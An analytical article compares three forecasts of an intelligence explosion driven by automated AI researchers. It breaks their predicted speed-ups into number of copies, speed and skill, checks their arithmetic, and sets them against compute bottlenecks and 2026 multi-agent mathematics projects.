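# Intelligence explosion forecasts built on millions of parallel automated AI researchers

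## What are these forecasts, and how can copies, speed and skill be told apart?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical sharp acceleration of AI progress that begins once AI systems do the work of improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could design a successor better than itself. Recent versions of the argument add that a company that has trained one AI system able to do research can run a very large number of copies of it at the same time. Three widely read works from 2024 and 2025 base their forecasts on a workforce of such copies.

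### The three forecasts

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he launched it alongside an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). In the chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he argues that automated researchers, perhaps equivalent to 100 million humans, could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. Algorithmic progress means improvements in AI software that yield more capable or cheaper AI on the same hardware. Aschenbrenner measures it in orders of magnitude (OOMs, factors of ten) of effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. At his trend rate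 of half an OOM a year, a decade of progress is five OOMs, a factor of 100,000.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, is a dated scenario of the next few years, with technical supplements. One supplement, Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), starts from a "superhuman coder", an AI system that handles the coding side of AI research as well as a company's best engineer, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. Their median estimate for the time from there to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best human at every cognitive task, is about one year with no increase in training compute. Given a superhuman coder in March 2027, their 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Alexander, in *Introducing AI 2027*, suggested reading the scenario as roughly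 an 80th-percentile fast case. The team's later *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's earlier model did.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a March 2025 research paper for the organisation Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to stand in for human researchers will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. A century of progress here means as much as a hundred years would bring at roughly the pace of the last hundred. They give no fixed date for the decade, which would begin soon after the total research effort of AI systems matches that of humans. They estimate that AI research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year in early 2025.

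A decade in a year and a century in a decade are both tenfold accelerations, but they apply to different kinds of research. *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* are about AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers. MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast progress across all research, including drug trials and particle physics. They expect slow fields to lag and think mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could raise the average enough to compensate. So AI research could speed up tenfold without research as a whole advancing by a century in a decade.

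### Copies, and the computing power behind them

Every human researcher needs decades of upbringing and education. A trained model, however, is a file of numbers called weights, and loading that file onto a second set of chips creates a second researcher that knows everything the first one knows. Aschenbrenner adds that a company can teach one automated researcher its codebase and habits, then copy the trained researcher. Trammell (2026) likewise notes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that new copies can start with identical weights and working context.

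Inference compute, the computing power that runs trained models, limits the number of copies. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) convert it into a headcount in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* OpenAI can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and models use about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that take a human up to one workday. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million human researchers, within a factor of ten either way, provided that expert-level systems need no more compute to run than today's models.

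This kind of division combines the number of copies with their speed. Ten copies at human speed and one copy at ten times human speed produce the same number of tokens, so both count as ten researchers even though they are different workforces.

Running more copies also doesn't add the compute needed to test their ideas. A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to train a model, if only a small one, to find out whether it works. This takes experiment compute, so if the number of copies doubles while the experimental chips stay the same, each copy gets half as many. A company can shift chips between the two uses, but running more researchers then leaves fewer chips for experiments. Aschenbrenner accepts this. He treats research effort and experiment compute as complementary inputs, and allows that the automated researchers might end up "sitting around waiting for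 their jobs to finish".

### A formula for the three ways to add effort

A company can add research effort by running more copies (N), running each copy faster (s), or making each copy better at the work (q).

Speed here means how quickly a copy thinks or finishes tasks, compared with a human. Making copies faster differs from adding more of them because some research steps depend on earlier ones. If a problem takes twenty steps in strict order, twenty copies solve it no sooner than one, while a single copy running twenty times faster solves it in a twentieth of the time.

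Skill is how good the work is, regardless of its speed. It includes research taste, the ability to choose the right experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a chess game to illustrate why numbers may not replace skill. In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat "the world", a team in which four strong players suggested moves and tens of thousands of participants analysed them and voted.

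Writing A for the level of AI software, a simplified formula keeps the three apart:

growth rate of A = c · N^λ · s · q · A^(−β)

The constant c only sets the units. The formula is simplified for explanation, and none of the three works uses it in this form. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a similar formula from the economics of growth, as do Chan and colleagues, but with a single term for total research effort, so that λ applies to all of it. Here speed is exempt from λ because the penalty comes from people working side by side, and a team running at double speed does everything in half the time, including its meetings and mistakes. Skill is exempt by definition, since q = 2 describes a workforce skilled enough to make progress twice as fast.

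**The parallel penalty, λ,** determines how much progress speeds up when copies are added. With λ = 1, twice the copies give twice the progress. With λ = 0.5, doubling progress takes four times the copies, and with λ = 0, extra copies add nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75, so a hundredfold increase in effort speeds up progress only about thirtyfold. They add that AI might do better, because copies of a model are all equally able. On their account of work by Ekerdt and Wu, about half of the apparent penalty in human research arises because average ability falls as a field draws in more people.

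Trammell also points out that copies of one model share their biases. He suggests that quantum mechanics may have advanced faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than it would have with a hundred copies of Einstein. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes three AI workers improving a program that reads XML files, a common data format. A supervising agent had proposed a different task for each worker, but the experimenters withheld its instructions. All three workers added the same feature, and none improved the score. Later in the run, two of them submitted files that were identical except for one label. This amounts to a λ of about zero on one programming task, because nobody had assigned the workers different tasks. The penalty depends on how well the copies are organised as well as on how many there are.

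Historical data do not settle the value of λ. Chan and colleagues average published estimates for three subfields of AI research and get λ = 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of parallel researchers more than doubles their combined output. They also warn that computing power grew alongside research labour in those years, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from hardware. A λ above 1 is hard to reconcile with any account of duplicated work, and it is safer to treat the figure as a sign of poor data.

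**Ideas get harder to find (β).** Researchers find the easy improvements first. With β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same workforce can sustain. If the company only adds copies, at λ = 0.5 it needs four times as many to keep the old pace. More efficient models let the same chips run more copies, so better software supplies some of the increase. If doubling A also doubles N and changes nothing else, growth speeds up only when λ is larger than β. Much of this literature tries to estimate the ratio λ/β, called the "returns to research" r.

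Now a worked example, with λ = 0.5 and A held at its starting level. Multiply the copies by 900 and progress goes 30 times faster, since the square root of 900 is 30. Thirty times the skill does as much with no extra copies, and so does thirty times the speed. Or take 900 times the raw work and divide it up differently:

| How the company adds 900 times the work | Progress, if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
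| 900 times the copies, at the old speed | 30 times faster |
| 30 times the copies, each 30 times faster | about 164 times faster |
| The same number of copies, each 900 times faster | 900 times faster |

A forecast that reports only the total has left out most of what decides the answer.

Companies can trade copies for speed, up to a point. Aschenbrenner cites an estimate by Jacob Steinhardt that the chips running k³ copies of a model can instead run one copy k² times faster. With k = 5, a company gives up 125 copies for a single copy at 25 times the speed, and its raw output falls to a fifth. Under the formula, progress still more than doubles if λ = 0.5, but drops by a third if λ = 0.75. The break-even point is λ = 2/3, well inside the disputed range.

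### What fixed experiment compute does to speed

The formula so far includes no waiting time, so speeding up researchers speeds up research by the same factor. Suppose instead that a researcher spends a week designing and coding an experiment, then a week waiting for the training run. If the researcher becomes thirty times faster, the first week shrinks to under six hours but the second is still a week, so research moves only 1.9 times faster. Even infinite speed would only double the pace. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones treats the strength of such bottlenecks as a separate factor in how AI affects a field, alongside the share of tasks AI performs and how productive it is at them.

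Real labs are more flexible than this. Fast researchers can use their spare time to check code for bugs before a run, stop hopeless runs early, or find smaller experiments that answer the same question. Economists often model this limited flexibility by letting thought substitute for equipment at a worsening rate. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, which covers the whole economy, tenfold progress takes about 21 times the cognitive effort if research needs only thinking, and about 80 times if physical labour and equipment stay fixed. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that an AI company whose staff worked thirty times faster with the same compute would make progress about seven times faster, a figure they extrapolate from small informal polls.

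Scarce hardware limits the benefit of skill less than that of copies or speed, at least when the skill is research taste. A researcher who picks better experiments gets more out of each chip-hour, while a faster one only starts waiting for chips sooner. Kokotajlo and Lifland rely heavily on this effect. They expect hardware limits and delays to cause sharply diminishing returns unless the choice of experiments improves.

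### The implied exponent

The three works state their inputs and outputs in different units, so comparing them takes a common yardstick. The implied exponent is one:

implied exponent = log(speed-up) ÷ log(added effort)

Both quantities are multiples of the starting level, and the base of the logarithm makes no difference. An exponent of 1 means no loss: a hundred times the effort gives a hundred times the progress. An exponent of 0 means no gain at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse's thirtyfold speed-up from a hundredfold effort comes out at 0.74, Kokotajlo and Lifland's sevenfold from thirtyfold speed at 0.57, and the researcher who waits a week for every training run at 0.19. Small differences matter a great deal once the added effort is large:

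| Implied exponent | Speed-up from 100 times the effort | Speed-up from 1,000,000 times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 32,000 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

The implied exponent includes every loss, whether from duplicated work or a shortage of chips, while λ covers only the loss from working in parallel. The implied exponent excludes β because it compares the pace before and after the added effort at the same level of software.

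An exponent found at one scale may not hold at another. If the exponent λ were constant and above zero, enough researchers could produce progress at any speed, which Trammell thinks is plainly wrong. He writes that no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. He proposes a limit on how many researchers a field can use at once, which rises only as the tools for dividing and recombining their work improve. If this limit held the speed-up to tenfold, the implied exponent would be 0.5 for a hundredfold increase in effort and 0.17 for a millionfold increase. Economists have tested their models on growth rates of a few percent a year, as Chan and colleagues point out, but the forecasts concern workforces that grow by factors of thousands or millions.

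## How does Situational Awareness get from 100 million AI researchers to a tenfold speed-up?

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calculates the number of AI researchers in a footnote, using chips, prices and tokens. He gives no comparable calculation for the tenfold speed-up, which is a judgement he defends mostly by describing how good the researchers would be.

### From chips to researchers

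The footnote starts with a chip supply that by 2027 is equivalent to tens of millions of A100s, an Nvidia chip from 2020.

1. An A100 costs about $1 an hour.
2. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, cost about $0.03 per 1,000 tokens, so a dollar buys about 33,000 tokens.
3. Tens of millions of chips therefore produce about a trillion tokens an hour. (Thirty million chips give almost exactly that.)
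4. A person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour.
5. Dividing a trillion by 6,000 gives about 170 million, which Aschenbrenner rounds to 200 million human-researcher-equivalents. Setting aside half the chips for experiments leaves 100 million.

The calculation assumes that the much more capable models of 2027 will cost no more per token than GPT-4 Turbo did. Aschenbrenner argues that two trends roughly cancel. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, which relate the best size for a model to its training budget, a hundredfold increase in effective compute calls for a model ten times larger, which is ten times more expensive to run. But about half of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, comes from better algorithms. If those algorithms also make models cheaper to run, they offset the tenfold increase.

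Aschenbrenner's figure of 100 tokens a minute is a rough guess based on the pace of a person's inner monologue. Chan and colleagues use 500,000 tokens for an eight-hour research task, or about 62,500 an hour, which is ten times his rate. At their rate, his 100 million researchers become about 10 million. Those 10 million work around the clock, whereas the 20 million that Chan and colleagues estimate work eight hours a day. His forecast of the token supply has held up better. Half of his fleet would produce 12 trillion tokens a day in 2027, and OpenAI alone could already generate about 10 trillion a day in 2026.

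A company could also run fewer researchers at higher speed. Aschenbrenner assumes that copies start at about five times human speed, based on GPT-4 at its release. He then applies Steinhardt's trade with k = 5, which replaces 125 copies with one that is 25 times faster. This gives him about 1 million copies, each running at roughly 100 times human speed. He seems to have divided 100 million by 125 and rounded up. But a copy at five times human speed already counts as five human-researcher-equivalents, so 100 million equivalents are only 20 million copies, and the trade leaves 160,000.

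Aschenbrenner expects a larger speed-up from better algorithms than from this trade. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, released a year after the original GPT-4, ran about ten times faster with similar scores on reasoning tests. He thinks automated researchers would find a tenfold or hundredfold speed-up almost at once. Soon after automation begins, he expects 100 million automated researchers to work at 100 times human speed, each doing a year's work in a few days.

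### A million times the effort for ten times the progress

A leading lab in 2024 had a few hundred researchers. Aschenbrenner rounds the increase in effort to a millionfold and estimates that it would speed up algorithmic progress tenfold, from half an order of magnitude a year to five. The implied exponent is log 10 ÷ log 1,000,000, or one sixth. This is far below the 0.57 and 0.74 implied by the other two forecasts' figures, and counting the hundredfold speed as extra effort would lower it further. Because his estimate already discounts nearly all of the added effort, he says the tenfold figure "seems conservative if anything".

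With an exponent this low, the speed-up depends only weakly on the number of researchers. Each factor of ten in the workforce changes the speed-up by a factor of about 1.5, so cutting 100 million researchers to 10 million lowers it from tenfold to about sevenfold. Aschenbrenner says that the exact numbers matter little beyond showing that the idea is plausible. The exponent of one sixth is also only an average over six orders of magnitude, so the first thousand copies might supply most of the gain and the rest almost none.

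His reasons for expecting the tenfold gain fall under all three headings:

| Advantage over human researchers | Comes from | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|
| Decades of labour spent checking every line of code | Number | Fewer training runs lost to bugs |
| One researcher trained, then copied | Number | No hiring or induction of new staff |
| A year's work in a few days | Speed | Design, coding and analysis take almost no time |
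| Intuition from every paper and every past experiment | Skill | Better choice of experiments |
| The ability of the best human researchers in every copy | Skill | More progress from the same chips |

For the last of these, he imagines 100 million "automated Alec Radfords", named after an OpenAI researcher behind many of the company's most important advances.

Extra researchers bring no extra experiment compute, so Aschenbrenner has to argue that they would get ten times as much out of each chip. Colleagues at AI labs told him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. An intern at one lab described repeatedly proposing experiments whose results a senior researcher could already predict. The AI researcher Jason Wei has said that people who can intuitively get an experiment's many settings right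 the first time are "surely 10-100x AI researchers".

Most of this is skill, and the rest is thinking time turned into better experiments. Situational Awareness expects a 2027 training cluster to have room for 100,000 experiments a year at the scale of GPT-4. That is one experiment a year for every thousand of the 100 million researchers, so they could spend a thousand researcher-years preparing each run.

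A tenfold speed-up does not seem to require 100 million AI researchers. If some people already make ten times the progress of their colleagues with the same compute, as Aschenbrenner reports, then a few thousand copies of one such person might deliver most of it. But the evidence that such people exist is anecdotal, and none of those described had so little compute that they could run only a thousandth of an experiment a year.

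### Would the chips run out first?

Aschenbrenner credits a friend, James Bradbury, with what he considers the best version of the compute objection. Academic machine learning has at least tens of thousands of researchers, while perhaps a thousand people inside the labs produce most of the progress at the frontier. If extra research effort sped up progress so much, the academics should be contributing far more. Bradbury argues that they don't because they lack compute.

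Aschenbrenner answers that the academics number in the thousands after adjusting for quality, and that until recently most of them didn't work on large language models at all. Those who do lack the labs' unpublished knowledge, so they often improve on badly tuned baselines and nobody can tell whether the improvement is real. They also can't read every paper or work at 100 times human speed. He cites Google DeepMind as a counterexample, since it reportedly had much more experiment compute than OpenAI but didn't pull far ahead in algorithms.

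These replies weaken Bradbury's inference, since academics differ from lab researchers in too many ways for compute to be the only possible explanation. The DeepMind comparison rests on a rumour. The first reply also implies that the value of copies depends on their ability, because it treats tens of thousands of less able researchers as worth only a few thousand good ones.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, between researchers and research compute. It measures how easily a lab can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. If σ is above 1, enough researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, the supply of chips limits research effort, however many researchers there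 are. In their formula, with σ = 0.5 and equal weight on the two inputs, an unlimited workforce would only double effective research effort.

The estimate comes from how labs respond to prices. Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and labs bought far more of it per employee. In their first version, Whitfill and Wu use these changes without adjustment and find σ = 2.58. At that value, a lab will use about six times as much compute per person if salaries double relative to the price of compute.

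The second version assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. Labs then need near-frontier experiments, and the price of each one rose faster than salaries because frontier models grew so quickly. Labs kept paying for them, which suggests that they had no good substitute. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

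So the same data support both sides, and they are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every lab in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this assumption determines the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. The first result is also uncertain, since it fell from above 1 to 0.89 when they recalculated chip prices.

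Both versions also treat all researchers as equally able, which leaves out Aschenbrenner's main reply. In the second version, his argument corresponds to a rise in x, which measures how far a lab can extrapolate from small experiments. If a run at a thousandth of frontier scale predicts the full-sized result, x is 1,000. Whitfill and Wu hold x fixed, but Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to raise it by learning to predict the results of large runs from small ones, or from the first 1% of training. A tenfold rise in x would give a lab ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips, even if researchers and experiments could not substitute for each other at all.

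Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute "mixed". They think Whitfill and Wu's results rule out a software-only explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but say nobody yet knows whether experiments must grow that way. Results from small experiments may not hold at large scale, but researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small ones.

They also point out that more efficient algorithms would not remove the bottleneck by themselves, because they would increase effective compute for frontier training and for experiments by the same factor. That undercuts another of Aschenbrenner's replies, that every OOM of training efficiency gives the researchers an OOM more compute for experiments. The researchers could run more experiments at the old scale, but not if the experiments have to grow along with the models.

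### Diminishing returns and the one-time boost

Ideas get harder to find, but Aschenbrenner argues that 100 million researchers with enough compute would still speed up progress. He calls it a "knife-edge" assumption that they would only maintain the old pace, because the increase in effort would have to match the increase in difficulty almost exactly. At half an order of magnitude a year, algorithms improve a hundredfold in four years. He guesses that a leading lab's research staff grew about tenfold in that time, from tens of people to hundreds, and progress kept up. The next hundredfold improvement should then take thousands of researchers, far fewer than the 100 million he expects.

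Situational Awareness takes the same figures to suggest that progress could sustain itself. A hundredfold improvement in software would allow a hundred times more automated research, and only ten times more is needed to sustain the pace. Other estimates of the returns to research vary widely, and the labs' computing power also grew in those years.

Situational Awareness also argues that the explosion could bring large gains even if it did not sustain itself. Economists distinguish a growth effect, which is a permanently higher rate of progress, from a level effect, which is a one-time gain after which the old rate returns. If a country raised its spending on science from 1% to 20% of GDP, its growth rate would eventually fall back, but only after decades of much faster growth. Situational Awareness argues that a millionfold increase in research effort could likewise bring many orders of magnitude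 of progress before the speed-up faded.

*Situational Awareness* has already discounted a millionfold increase in research effort to a tenfold speed-up, but diminishing returns then reduce that speed-up. How quickly they do so depends on how much the labs' earlier hiring helped. If λ was 0.5 in those years, and a tenfold increase in staff just offset a hundredfold improvement in software, the formula from the previous section gives β = 0.25. If the workforce and its compute stay fixed after the jump, a tenfold pace then decays to the old pace after four OOMs, and the full five OOMs take almost six years. If λ was as low as one sixth all along, they take about twenty months. To get five OOMs in one year, better software has to keep adding copies or making them more skilled, and the experiments have to keep up.

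Aschenbrenner also allows for a slower start, because the last 10% of a researcher's job may be the hardest to automate. On this path, AI speeds up the work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026/27 and speeds up progress at least threefold in 2027/28, when it can do over 90% of the job and people remain the bottleneck for the rest. The tenfold pace arrives in 2028/29. For comparison, Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic as reporting that AI completed 1% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August.

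### What large teams of agents have done

When Aschenbrenner wrote *Situational Awareness*, nobody had run a large team of AI agents on one research problem. By late 2026 several companies had done so in mathematics. Most of these projects were formalisations, in which the agents rewrite a known proof in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step.

In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of agents completed the first computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, which mathematicians had expected to take years. The agents wrote about 6 billion tokens. That equals about 500 working years of human thought at Aschenbrenner's rate of 6,000 tokens an hour, or about 50 at Chan and colleagues' rate. The AI researchers Aschenbrenner forecasts for 2027 would together produce as many tokens in under a minute.

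The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. According to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), the agents also duplicated work. Anthropic's team fixed this by moving to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which statements depend on which, so each agent can find an unproved statement that is ready to work on.

Two months later, a team of 1,000 agents repeated the proof in 28.7 hours, about nine times faster (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). The larger team doesn't explain the whole gain, because the agents also ran on a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the first proof. They needed only a third as many tokens, which accounts for a factor of three in the speed-up. So the thousand agents together wrote only about three times as many tokens an hour as the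 original dozens, presumably because many of them spent much of the time waiting.

A project at Tsinghua University gives a cleaner measurement of the speed-up from parallel work. Its system, FormaTheoria, has formalised part of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. 韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that running independent tasks in parallel made the work 4.2 times faster. The project's map contains 30,298 statements, and its longest chain of dependent statements has 458 levels. If every statement took equally long, no number of AI copies could finish more than about 66 times faster than a single copy.

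The company Axiom Math then formalised the whole classification, whose original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the time at 24 days, with engineers and mathematicians directing dozens of agents. The agents started with a blueprint of about a hundred milestones, so they didn't have to work out how to divide up the job. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues show the blueprint in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

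Formalisation probably makes parallel copies look more useful than they would be in AI research. The argument already exists in print, so a team can split it into thousands of exact statements before starting. Lean checks each proof, so an agent can build on a colleague's result without having to trust it. None of this requires a training run. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, said Anthropic's result reveals nothing about mathematics and everything about what formalisation can now do.

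Discovery is closer to what Aschenbrenner has in mind. In September 2026 OpenAI said that 10,000 of its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reported that mathematicians outside the company had not yet reviewed the paper. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) reported that researchers at New York University and Anthropic alleged OpenAI had used leaked research details. In any case, one run with 10,000 agents can't show how long 100 agents would have taken.

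AI research is harder to divide into separate tasks. Two changes to a training method may each help alone but interfere when combined, and the results of a small experiment may not hold for a large model. Someone also has to decide which of many partly supported ideas to test in the next large run. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with well-defined requests and results, but struggle as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy.

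## How does AI 2027 divide its speed-up between copies, speed and skill?

*AI 2027* forecasts a much larger speed-up than *Situational Awareness* from a much smaller workforce. OpenBrain, the fictional company in the scenario, has the equivalent of about 1.5 million human researchers when it automates coding in March 2027, while Aschenbrenner expects 100 million. By the end of 2027, OpenBrain's algorithms improve about 2,000 times faster than they would without AI. Aschenbrenner forecasts a tenfold speed-up, and most of the difference comes from the skill of OpenBrain's AI researchers.

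### Four milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland express the speed-up as an AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 5 means that a week of algorithmic progress with AI help equals five weeks without it, on the same hardware. The multiplier includes time spent waiting for experiments but not diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland account for those separately by estimating how many years human researchers alone, with fixed hardware, would need to get from one milestone to the next.

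| Milestone | Ability | Multiplier | Years to the next milestone, humans only | Time with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Matches the company's best coder on all coding for AI research | 5 | 4 | 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Matches the best human researcher on all AI research | 25 | 19 | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Far better than the best human at AI research | 250 | 95 | 2 months |
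| Superintelligence | Far better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 | – | – |

These are medians with enormous ranges. The 80% interval for the 95-year median runs from 2.4 years to a million years. The 4-year median in the top row excludes a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.

The three research milestones in AI 2027 all require the same number of agents and the same speed, so only skill has to change from one to the next. The company must be able to use about 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, and each agent must finish its tasks 30 times faster than the best human. An agent can use several copies at once, so OpenBrain's 200,000 copies count as 50,000 agents.

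A superhuman coder makes coding roughly 100 times faster but research only 5 times faster, because people still choose the experiments and the chips still take just as long to run them. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the fivefold speed-up by listing what a lab could do if coding took almost no time. Labs normally split their chips among several teams so that the chips don't sit idle while one team is coding. With near-instant coding, a lab could give all its chips to the most important project for a while, which they guess would speed up research by 1.5x to 3x. The rest comes from smaller experiments, fewer bugs and more elaborate tests.

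### How 900 times the labour becomes 26x

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the multiplier for a superhuman AI researcher in three ways. Their "Method 2" separates copies, speed and skill by starting with a company's human researchers and changing them one step at a time.

1. **Thirty times the speed gives 7x.** A researcher who works 30 times faster has one thirtieth of the compute per hour of thinking. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenth of the compute would cut their pace to 60%. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 40% for frontier labs, whose work needs more compute, and extrapolate to 22% for a thirtieth. Thirty times 22% is about 7.
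2. **Thirty times the researchers give another 3x.** The extra staff can argue over the design of each experiment and pursue theory that needs few chips. The 3x is a guess, with a range of 1.5x to 6x.
3. **Raising everyone to the level of the best gives 2.5x.** Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends, all current or former staff of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25x. A real company already has some excellent people, so they take the square root.
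4. **Lost diversity costs about half.** To allow for the blind spots that copies share, a "wild" guess multiplies progress by somewhere between 0.25 and 0.95.

Multiplied together, these come to about 26x. The first step contains a small error. The formula in their footnote gives 26%, not 22%, so the 7x should be nearly 8x. This matters less than the disagreement between the two forecasters. Lifland would raise the 7x to about 10x because AI systems don't sleep.

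Having 30 times as many copies gives a 3x speed-up, which implies an exponent of 0.32, compared with 0.57 for speed. If the loss of diversity is attributed to the copies, their contribution falls to 1.5x and their exponent to 0.12. On a logarithmic scale, speed then accounts for about 60% of the 26x total, skill for 28% and copies for 12%. But the loss could just as well be attributed to skill, since it comes from replacing a varied staff with duplicates of its best member. Copies would then keep their 3x, and skill's contribution would fall to 1.25x.

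The split between copies and speed also depends on the order of the steps. Speed comes first, so the extra copies join a company whose researchers are already short of chips. Thirty times as many researchers at ordinary speed would also have a thirtieth of the compute each. If copies came first and never duplicated one another's work, the same poll arithmetic would give 7x for copies and 3x for speed. In either order, 900 times the labour speeds up progress 21 times before any change in skill or diversity. With λ = 0.5 and no shortage of chips, the same copies and speed would give 164x.

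"Method 1" gives more weight to copies. It lists the ways a superhuman researcher would improve on a superhuman coder, and assigns 2x to 8x to better research taste "via quantity" and 1.5x to 5x to better taste "via quality". So the number of copies improves taste more than the ability of each copy does, presumably because many copies can deliberate over the same decision. But combined with the other items on the list, these factors produce a multiplier of 417x, which Kokotajlo and Lifland reject as too high without identifying which factors are responsible.

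Method 3 uses a survey of five current or former employees of frontier labs, who estimated how fast AI would progress if each employee had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast. Their answers ranged from 1.5x to 20x and averaged about 5x. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this because software accounts for only half of ordinary AI progress, then multiply by 2.5 for skill to get 24x. They were surprised by how close this was to 26x, and settled on 25x. But Method 3 makes no deduction for lost diversity, and would give about 12x with the deduction from Method 2.

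### From 25x to 2,000x on skill alone

By definition, a superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the best human researcher by twice as much as the best exceeds the median. The eight friends attribute 3.25x of the 6.25x difference between median and best to research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland square the 3.25, round the result to 10, and raise the multiplier from 25x to 250x. For superintelligence, they estimate another 1.25 jumps of the same size. That would raise the multiplier by a further factor of 18, which they reduce to 8 because they expect diminishing returns.

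The full 2,000x speed-up is therefore roughly the product of 7x for speed, 1.5x for copies after accounting for lost diversity, and 200x for skill. Without the last two jumps in skill, the multiplier would stay at 25x, and the 114 years of human research between a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence would take about four and a half years. The rising multiplier cuts that to less than six months.

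The forecast relies on better-chosen experiments getting more out of the same chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland use this point to answer an objection based on Amdahl's law, that if AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research can't go more than ten times faster. The answer is sound but incomplete, because it leaves open how much better than the best human anyone could be at choosing experiments. They see no sign that ability levels off near the top of the human range, and guess that there is room to improve by at least a factor of 1,000. Eight people's impressions of their colleagues are very little evidence for such a large extrapolation.

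A second supplement tells the same story in chips. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, projects how many copies OpenBrain would run in each quarter of 2027 and how fast, measured in tokens per second. The scenario itself has about a third fewer copies than Dean does:

| 2027 | Copies, Dean | Copies, scenario | Speed, Dean | Multiplier, Dean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 300,000 | 200,000 (Agent-3, March) | 230 | 4x |
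| April–June | 400,000 | 250,000 (Agent-3, June) | 290 | 10x |
| July–September | 500,000 | 300,000 (Agent-4, September) | 360 | 50x |
| October–December | 600,000 | 400,000 (Agent-5, November) | 430 | 2,000x |

In Dean's figures, copies double over the year and speed rises by a factor of 1.9, so the workforce produces 3.7 times as many tokens, while the progress multiplier grows 500-fold. Even if progress rose in proportion to tokens, skill would have to account for a factor of more than 130. Dean's summary gives about a million copies at the end of the year, which conflicts with his table, but using that larger number would make little difference to this result.

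Dean also holds the share of compute that runs AI researchers at 6% all year, because a larger share would leave too few chips for experiments, whose own share rises from 14% to 35%. Within the 6%, the company can trade copies for speed. A thousand of Dean's projected inference chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350. At Method 2's exponents, these options are equivalent, because running 30 times faster gains a factor of 7 and having 99.8% fewer copies loses a factor of 7. Dean guesses that the company would want a rough balance.

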